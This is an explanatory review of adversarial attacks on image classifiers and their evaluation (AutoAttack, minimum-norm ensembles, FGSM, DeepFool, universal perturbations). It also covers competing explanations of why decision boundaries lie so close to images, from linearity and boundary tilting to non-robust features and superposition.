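No single attack is best on every image, so researchers usually test a defence with several. AutoAttack runs four in sequence: APGD with two losses, FAB, and the Square attack, which does not use gradients. APGD is based on FGSM, and FAB is based on DeepFool. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed perturbation size.

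Scionis and colleagues found that rankings of defences at a single perturbation size depend heavily on the size chosen. When they varied the size in ℓ2, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. In July 2026 they proposed replacing the single size with full curves, computed with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks.

Their pool includes none of the four older attacks. It contains PDPGD, the related PDGD, FMN, DDN, σ-zero, ALMA (an ℓ1 and ℓ2 attack), and APGD-min (a new version of APGD). APGD-min first estimates the distance to the boundary as DeepFool does, by dividing the gap in logits by the dual norm of that gap's gradient. Like FMN, it uses the estimate only to limit the perturbation's size, and adjusts the limit as it runs.

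Scionis and colleagues built an ensemble by starting with no attacks and repeatedly giving more queries to whichever attack raised the average optimality score most per added query. An attack could also receive queries for random restarts or for runs aimed at particular classes. They chose the allocations on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others.

The best single attack is not always useful in an ensemble. DDN, which ranks first in ℓ2 on AttackBench, receives no queries in any of the ℓ2 ensembles, presumably because the other attacks already cover the images it does well on. In ℓ0, σ-zero dominates and receives 3,200 of the 4,000 queries in the smallest ensemble.

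The table shows average optimality scores on the 13 test networks.

| Norm | AutoAttack | Ensemble, 4,000 queries | Ensemble, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | – | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

This comparison favours the ensembles because the reference curve comes from the same pool of attacks as they do, and because AutoAttack's curve is an approximation that joins its results at ten perturbation sizes with straight lines.

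Comparing robust accuracy at the standard perturbation sizes avoids both problems, though it favours AutoAttack, which targets one size at a time. With 12,000 queries, the ensembles gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack by an average of 1.5 percentage points in ℓ2 and 0.6 points in ℓ1, while AutoAttack gave the lower figure in ℓ∞ by 0.2 points. The difference can be larger on individual networks. For one ImageNet defence, robust accuracy at an ℓ2 size of 3 was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble.

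AutoAttack often needs fewer queries, because it stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds. At the standard sizes, it used about 200 queries per image on the weakest network tested and about 7,000 on the strongest. It also includes the Square attack to guard against defences that obscure gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles cannot faithfully evaluate such defences, because they rely entirely on gradients.

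### What the four attacks are still good for

All four attacks still appear in recent surveys. *SDM* (2026) lists FGSM and EAD among representative gradient attacks, and *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes FGSM, DeepFool and JSMA side by side. However, each has stronger replacements as the main test of a defence.

Even a weak attack can show that a defence fails. Every adversarial example it finds is real, so further queries can only lower the measured robustness. Scionis and colleagues give an example in which one network's ℓ∞ curve after 4,000 queries already lay below another's after 12,000. Running another 8,000 queries on the weaker network could only have widened the gap. Similarly, if FGSM fools a network on most images at some ε, that is enough to show that the network is vulnerable to perturbations of that size. If FGSM fails, the network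 may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack.

FGSM's other main use is in training, where it makes an adversarial example with a single gradient calculation (*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, 2026). Many transfer attacks also build on its sign step. IE-FGSM, one of those Wang and colleagues review, averages the gradient at the current image with the gradient at a point slightly ahead, which steadies the direction of the step.

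DeepFool is useful as a component of other attacks that need to reach the decision boundary quickly, such as SparseFool. Stopping early lowers DeepFool's benchmark score but is an advantage in this role.

JSMA suits small inputs in which an attacker can alter only a few features. Combey and colleagues report that it makes nine adversarial examples from MNIST digits in two seconds on a dual-core laptop, and that researchers also use it in intrusion and anomaly detection. The weighted version is the better choice here because it succeeds more often and adds almost no computation per step.

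EAD remains competitive for ℓ1 distances on large images. In the ImageNet tests, it scored 90.7% against PDPGD's 97.3% and took less than a quarter of the running time.

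## What the attacks show about decision boundaries

FGSM, DeepFool, JSMA and EAD all use gradients, so how well they work depends on the shape of the decision boundaries they cross. Researchers have used the attacks, along with direct measurements, to study how flat those boundaries are, why they pass so close to ordinary images, and why a perturbation made for one image or network often works on another.

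### Are networks locally linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image of a 4 along its FGSM direction and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network. The logits followed straight lines with bends between them, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. The straight pieces are only weak evidence that the network is close to linear, because a maxout network consists of linear functions and maxima, so its logits are piecewise linear along any line. The persistent wrong labels are better evidence, because the label would have kept changing if the logits had bent often and sharply.

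A linear score keeps growing with distance from the training data, so a nearly linear network should be confident about images unlike any it has seen. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this on 10,000 images of Gaussian noise. The maxout network assigned a probability above 50% to some digit on 98.35% of them, and a linear softmax classifier did so on 59.8%. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose confidence falls with distance from a stored pattern, did so on none of them.

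DeepFool's speed also suggests linearity, but less strongly than it seems to. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it usually needs fewer than three iterations, but Newton's method also converges quickly on smooth curves, and DeepFool took only two steps to cross the curved boundary in the two-pixel example. A low iteration count shows that a linear prediction is good enough to reach some point on the boundary. On ResNet-18, that point was usually far from the nearest boundary point.

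Comparing one-step and iterated attacks is a sharper test. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with changes of up to 4 grey levels, before and after fine-tuning it on DeepFool examples. The table gives the network's robust accuracy.

| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
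| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool, ℓ∞ version | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

On a linear classifier with two classes, all four attacks would give the same result. With ten classes, FGSM can also fail by moving the image toward the wrong class, so curvature may not fully explain its lower success rate. But DeepFool chooses its target class by distance, and it still left 11.0% of the images correctly classified. After fine-tuning, the attacks give nearly the same result, so the network has become more robust and more linear.

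### Measuring curvature

The curvature of a boundary in a given direction is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits it in that direction, so a flat boundary has zero curvature. Networks of rectified linear units have boundaries made of flat pieces. As *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out, the curvature of these boundaries is zero or undefined everywhere. For these networks, "curvature" has to mean bending over a small distance instead of at a single point.

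Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, found the nearest boundary point to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and computed the curvature there in every direction along the boundary. In both networks they tested, the boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions and clearly curved in only a few. The curved directions were largely the same from image to image. They collected the most curved directions around 100 training images and found that the boundary was also strongly curved in those directions around other images.

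The researchers measured how much of a perturbation's ℓ2 length lay within the 200 most curved shared directions, out of 3,072 dimensions. For random noise the share was 0.25, as expected by chance. For adversarial perturbations it was 0.64 on one network and 0.60 on the other, so 6.5% of the dimensions held 36% to 41% of the squared length. For the difference between two ordinary images it was about 0.1. Adversarial perturbations therefore lie disproportionately along the directions in which a linear approximation is least accurate.

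The 2018 study of curvature asked whether bending itself makes a network vulnerable. Suppose that the loss must rise by c to change the label, that its gradient at the image is g, and that its largest curvature is ν. If a quadratic approximation of the loss holds, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is at least

(‖g‖₂ / ν) · (√(1 + 2νc / ‖g‖₂²) − 1).

With ‖g‖₂ = 1 and c = 1, this lower bound is 1 when ν is close to 0, 0.5 when ν is 4, and 0.33 when ν is 12. The upper bound on the distance also falls as curvature rises. A loss that curves upward reaches the threshold at a shorter distance than a straight one with the same slope at the image.

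To test this on real networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained on ordinary images while penalizing the change in the input gradient between each image and a nearby point in a direction of high curvature. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 36.3% robust accuracy, compared with 0.0% after ordinary training and 43.7% after adversarial training. On a wider network, the figures were 41.4%, 0.0% and 45.8%. Lowering curvature brought most of the benefit of adversarial training, which suggests that low curvature is a cause of robustness and not just a side effect.

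The curvature of the loss differs from that of the boundary, however. The four-pixel classifier has a flat boundary, but its loss has a curvature of p₁(1 − p₁)‖w‖₂² ≈ 2.3 along w, because cross-entropy is itself curved. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for the curvature of the boundary itself and checked it on simple shapes. In measurements around 50 CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training flattened the boundary, mostly close to the images. The training method affected curvature much more than the architecture or the accuracy did. A broader study that includes rectified linear units has yet to be done.

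Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) showed in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* that the curvature of the decision boundary can grow exponentially with the number of layers in deep networks with random weights. The boundaries measured so far in trained image networks are much flatter in most directions. These networks are linear enough that a single gradient step fools them on many images, but too curved for that step to find the nearest boundary reliably.

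### Why noise misses a nearby boundary

Random noise has to be about √d times as large as the best perturbation to cross a flat boundary, where d is the number of input values. Let r be the ℓ2 distance from the image to the boundary and n the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. Noise of length t in a random unit direction v moves the image t(v·n) toward the boundary, and the image crosses when t(v·n) exceeds r. The d squared coordinates of v sum to 1, so each averages 1/d. Because v is equally likely to point in any direction, the square of v·n also averages 1/d, and v·n is typically about 1/√d in size. The noise therefore needs a length of about √d · r.

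The noise length √d · r is a typical size rather than a sharp threshold. In high dimensions, √d(v·n) almost exactly follows a normal distribution, so noise of this length crosses a given flat boundary about 16% of the time.

DeepFool's average perturbation on GoogLeNet was 0.0019 times the norm of the image. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, and √d is 388, so by the rule, noise would need about 0.0019 × 388 ≈ 0.74 times the image's norm to have the same effect. A network can therefore cope with heavy noise even though its boundaries are very close to the image. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the boundary stays flat out to 388 times the distance at which DeepFool reached it, and because DeepFool's distance is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest boundary.

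Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, tested a more general version of the rule. They picked a random subspace of m dimensions and looked for the smallest perturbation within it that changed the label. On average, m/d of the squared length of n lies in such a subspace, so the perturbation should be √(d/m) · r long. They compared this prediction with measurements on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. For m between d/4 and d/100, the measured length averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction.

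At m = d/100, a mostly random perturbation needs to be only ten times as long as the shortest one that changes the label, which can still be too small to see. One demonstration used a subspace built from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". A faint combination of the words changed a photograph's label to "pineapple" without visibly changing the photograph.

For pure noise, where m = 1, they showed only an example. Their proof for curved boundaries also covers this case poorly, because it requires the curvature times the distance r to be at most about 0.2 · m/d, which is about one millionth for pure noise on ImageNet. Their plots of real boundaries suggested that the condition holds down to about m = d/1,000. Later measurements on VGG-19 by Franceschi and colleagues included pure noise.

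### What few-pixel attacks add

An attack can succeed by changing very few pixels even if none is unusually sensitive, as long as the decision boundary is nearby and roughly flat. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reports an average ℓ2 norm of about 50,000 grey levels for ImageNet photographs. DeepFool's distance on GoogLeNet is then about 0.0019 × 50,000 = 95 grey levels. If each of the d input values affected the score equally strongly, reaching the boundary would take a total change of √d × 95 ≈ 37,000 grey levels, however the attacker divided it up. With room to change each value by about 128 grey levels, the attacker would need to change only some 290 values, or 0.2% of the image.

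SparseFool changed 0.21% of the pixels on average in its ImageNet tests. The close match is partly luck, because the networks differed and real gradients are uneven. But it shows that sparse attacks can succeed mainly because they are allowed to change each pixel so much, though the choice of pixels also matters.

### Close in many directions

The shortest perturbation that reaches a single flat boundary runs along the boundary's normal n. Directions perpendicular to n never reach the boundary because they run parallel to it. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, Paiton and colleagues found the shortest adversarial perturbation, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for 50 directions.

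The distance to the boundary grew slowly, with most of the growth in the first few directions. On an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations became visible only beyond the fiftieth direction. The boundary also stayed fairly close in most of the directions sampled in between, though this counts only directions in which the boundary point was a valid image, at least 40% of the total for this network. Since a single flat boundary could not produce this result, the boundary must bend around the image, or boundaries with several other classes must lie nearby, or both.

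This is evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' early idea that adversarial examples occupy small, isolated pockets. Fawzi and colleagues found further evidence against it in their 2017 study of classification regions. They paired ordinary ImageNet images with images of something else that an attack had pushed into the same class. For all 1,000 pairs, they found a continuous path between the two images along which CaffeNet never changed its label, so the adversarial examples were in the same connected region as genuine members of the class.

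### One perturbation for many images

The same perturbation can fool a network on most of its inputs. To build such a *universal perturbation* v, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start with v = 0 and go through a set of training images:

1. If adding v already changes the label of the current image, go on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, run DeepFool from the image plus v and add the resulting step to v.
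3. Project v back onto the permitted ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball.

They repeat this until v changes the labels of a set share of the training images. They computed v from 10,000 training images, limiting its size to 2,000 grey levels in ℓ2 or 10 in ℓ∞, and measured how many of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images changed label. The last column gives the range of results when they applied the ℓ∞ perturbation to the other five networks.

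| Network | ℓ2 perturbation | ℓ∞ perturbation | ℓ∞ perturbation on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9%–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1%–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8%–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6%–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2%–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5%–50.5% |

Even 500 training images, one for every two classes, gave a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images.

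The boundaries around different images must therefore be similar, but they need only be slightly similar. The ℓ2 limit of 2,000 is about 21 times the distance that DeepFool found for GoogLeNet. If a boundary is flat, a perturbation 21 times as long as the distance to it will cross it when the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular is at least 1/21, or about 0.05. For a random direction, the cosine is typically 0.003. The curved directions that Fawzi and colleagues found around many images are a plausible source of the similarity.

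A single network can also have many universal perturbations. By shuffling the training images, the team got five different ones for GoogLeNet, and the cosine similarity between any two was at most 0.1. This variety makes it hard to remove the weakness through training. After the team fine-tuned VGG-F on images altered with ten universal perturbations, a newly computed one still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before fine-tuning.

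### From one network to another

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on the same task resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, they made FGSM examples on a deep maxout network and gave them to a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the maxout network and the second model were both wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

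The higher figure fits the linearity hypothesis. But models would sometimes agree even without any linearity, because certain digits look alike and most models confuse them. This may explain the RBF network's 54.3%, although Goodfellow and colleagues attribute it to a linear component in the network's behaviour. They do not claim that their hypothesis covers every case.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how much of the space of adversarial perturbations two networks share. They searched for perpendicular directions that each fool a network at a fixed ℓ2 size ε. They spread the gradient over all the directions, whereas Paiton and colleagues started with the shortest perturbation, which leaves little of the gradient for the others. If the boundary is flat, with normal n and at distance r from the image, k perpendicular directions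 can each make an angle with n whose cosine is 1/√k, and so reach the boundary at a distance of √k · r. The largest possible k is therefore about (ε/r)², up to the number of dimensions.

At ε = 5 on MNIST, they found an average of 44 such directions on a fully connected network, of which 25 also fooled a second, deeper one. Random combinations of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Between two convolutional networks, they found 15 directions, of which only about 2 transferred. Doubling ε on a flat boundary quadruples these counts, and an ℓ2 size of 5 is large for MNIST, where attacks on undefended networks often need less than 2.

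Tramèr and colleagues compared the decision boundaries of a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. They moved test images toward an adversarial example, toward an image of another class, and in a random direction. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the image was to either. An adversarial example that goes slightly past one model's boundary is therefore likely to cross the other's.

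This also explains why adversarial examples transfer to some defended networks. In the adversarial direction, the average gap between the boundaries of two neural networks was 0.32 when neither had a defence and 0.63 when one was adversarially trained. The distance from the image to the first boundary was 1.64, so a perturbation of size 5 was easily large enough to cover both that distance and the gap.

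The 2024 survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* cites a finding that different ImageNet networks have dissimilar weights. This counts against a literal reading of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis, but networks with very different weights can still compute nearly the same function and so have similar decision boundaries.

Transfer rates also depend on the networks. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, FGSM examples made on a ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 54.6% of images, but a vision transformer on only 11.9%. Iterated attacks transfer less well, which fits the curvature findings, since their later steps probably follow bends specific to one network.

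Adversarial examples may fail to transfer between two models even when both are accurate and vulnerable. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

### Is linearity to blame?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear, so that many tiny changes add up. They also ruled out some alternative explanations. A generative model, trained to capture what the digits look like as well as to label them, still had an error rate of 97.5% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted all of them and 87.9% when it targeted only one, so quirks of individual networks cannot be the main cause.

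The curvature experiments found that robust networks are more linear near images than ordinary ones, which contradicts the claim that linearity itself is at fault. The distance to a flat boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖*, so a linear score is vulnerable if it is steep compared with its value at the image, and robust otherwise. Linearity explains why small changes add up, but not why the score is steep.

Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised other objections in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They constructed classes of images on which linear models have no adversarial examples, and noted that the perturbations that fool logistic regression on 3s and 7s look very different from those that fool GoogLeNet.

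### Boundaries near the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed instead that the boundary *tilts* in directions in which the training images hardly vary. Suppose that two-pixel images of class A are all (0.9, 0.5) and those of class B are all (0.1, 0.5). The classifier

f(x) = (x₁ − 0.5) + k(x₂ − 0.5)

labels every image correctly whatever the value of k, because the second pixel is always 0.5. But the ℓ2 distance from an image to the boundary is 0.4/√(1 + k²), which is 0.4 for k = 0 and 0.04 for k = 10. In the second case, the shortest perturbation changes almost only the second pixel, which has nothing to do with the classes. Accuracy on ordinary images gives training no reason to avoid this tilt. Tanay and Griffin found that strong regularisation reduces it and that weak regularisation lets the boundary tilt as the model overfits.

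*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt. In its experiments, adversarial examples for networks trained against stronger attacks stayed closer to the surface on which ordinary images lie, as the conjecture implies. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training usually increased the variety of classes near an image and made those classes less likely to resemble the image's own. This is harder to reconcile with the conjecture, because if robust boundaries followed the natural differences between images more closely, one might expect the opposite.

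*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir and Melamed, 2021) has a similar starting point. It describes training in two phases. In the first, which is fast, the boundary moves very close to the surface containing the images. In the second, which is slow, the boundary forms shallow bulges that put each training image on its correct side. The shortest path from an image across the boundary then leads off the surface. This would explain why perturbations are so small and why they look like noise instead of the target class. The model also fits the finding that the boundary is close in many directions. Fawzi and colleagues found that the boundary curves in the same few directions across a dataset, and it is less clear why bulges around individual images should do this.

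### Perturbations that carry information

One experiment separates these accounts from the idea, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, that perturbations contain *non-robust features*, patterns that help to predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. In the experiment, as summarised in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), researchers perturbed training images toward a wrong class and labelled them with that class. For example, a picture of a dog, altered so that a network classified it as a cat, would be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images still classified unaltered images correctly.

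Tilting alone would not produce this result. In the two-pixel example with k = 10, the perturbed image of class A is about (0.896, 0.46), now labelled B, and that of class B is about (0.104, 0.54), now labelled A. The widest-margin linear classifier for these two points relies mainly on the first pixel, with the labels reversed, so it gets every original image wrong. The real experiment worked, so the perturbations must have contained something that also occurs in genuine images of the target class.

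The two ideas can still be combined. If the second pixel differed slightly between the classes, it would be a weak but useful clue, and tilting the boundary to use it would make the classifier vulnerable. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) notes that non-robust features also offer a simple explanation of transfer, because different networks trained on the same task can learn the same features. The dimpled manifold model does not obviously explain the relabelling result, since a perturbation that leads straight off the image surface need not contain information about the target class.

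### Features that share directions

The newest accounts explain these attacks by how the network represents features internally. A layer with a few hundred dimensions may have to represent thousands of features, such as fur, wheels or a particular texture. It can do this through *superposition*, in which features correspond to directions that are not all perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them together. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the target by 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same accumulation of small changes across pixels.

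Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When features were active less often, the networks packed more of them into the same space and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by how well a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct a layer's activity using a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks. Something other than superposition might explain the difference, although Gorton and Lewis could not think of another explanation.

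Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, offer the most direct evidence on how attacks transfer between networks. They trained small networks with fewer internal dimensions than classes to identify which class had the most evidence in the input. By changing how often the inputs for different classes were active together, they controlled how similar the arrangement of classes was across separately trained networks. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the arrangements were unrelated, 33% when they were partly constrained and 98% when they were nearly identical. When each class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

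They also found that PGD's perturbations matched the theoretical optimum with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is less surprising than it looks because these small networks were linear, so the optimum was just the ℓ2 solution for a flat boundary.

Vision transformers were trained with a narrow layer before the output, and the overlap between class directions was used to predict how an attack on one class would affect the logits of the others. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network was a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3%. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions in use from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

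Overlap between classes therefore predicts the structure of attacks well in compressed networks and poorly in less compressed ones, though features in earlier layers could still interfere. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and regard it as a complement to the older explanations. It is compatible with the explanation based on non-robust features. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment worked because the perturbations activated mixtures of useful features. To measure how much of an ordinary image classifier's vulnerability comes from superposition, researchers would have to change only the amount of superposition, and Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing that.
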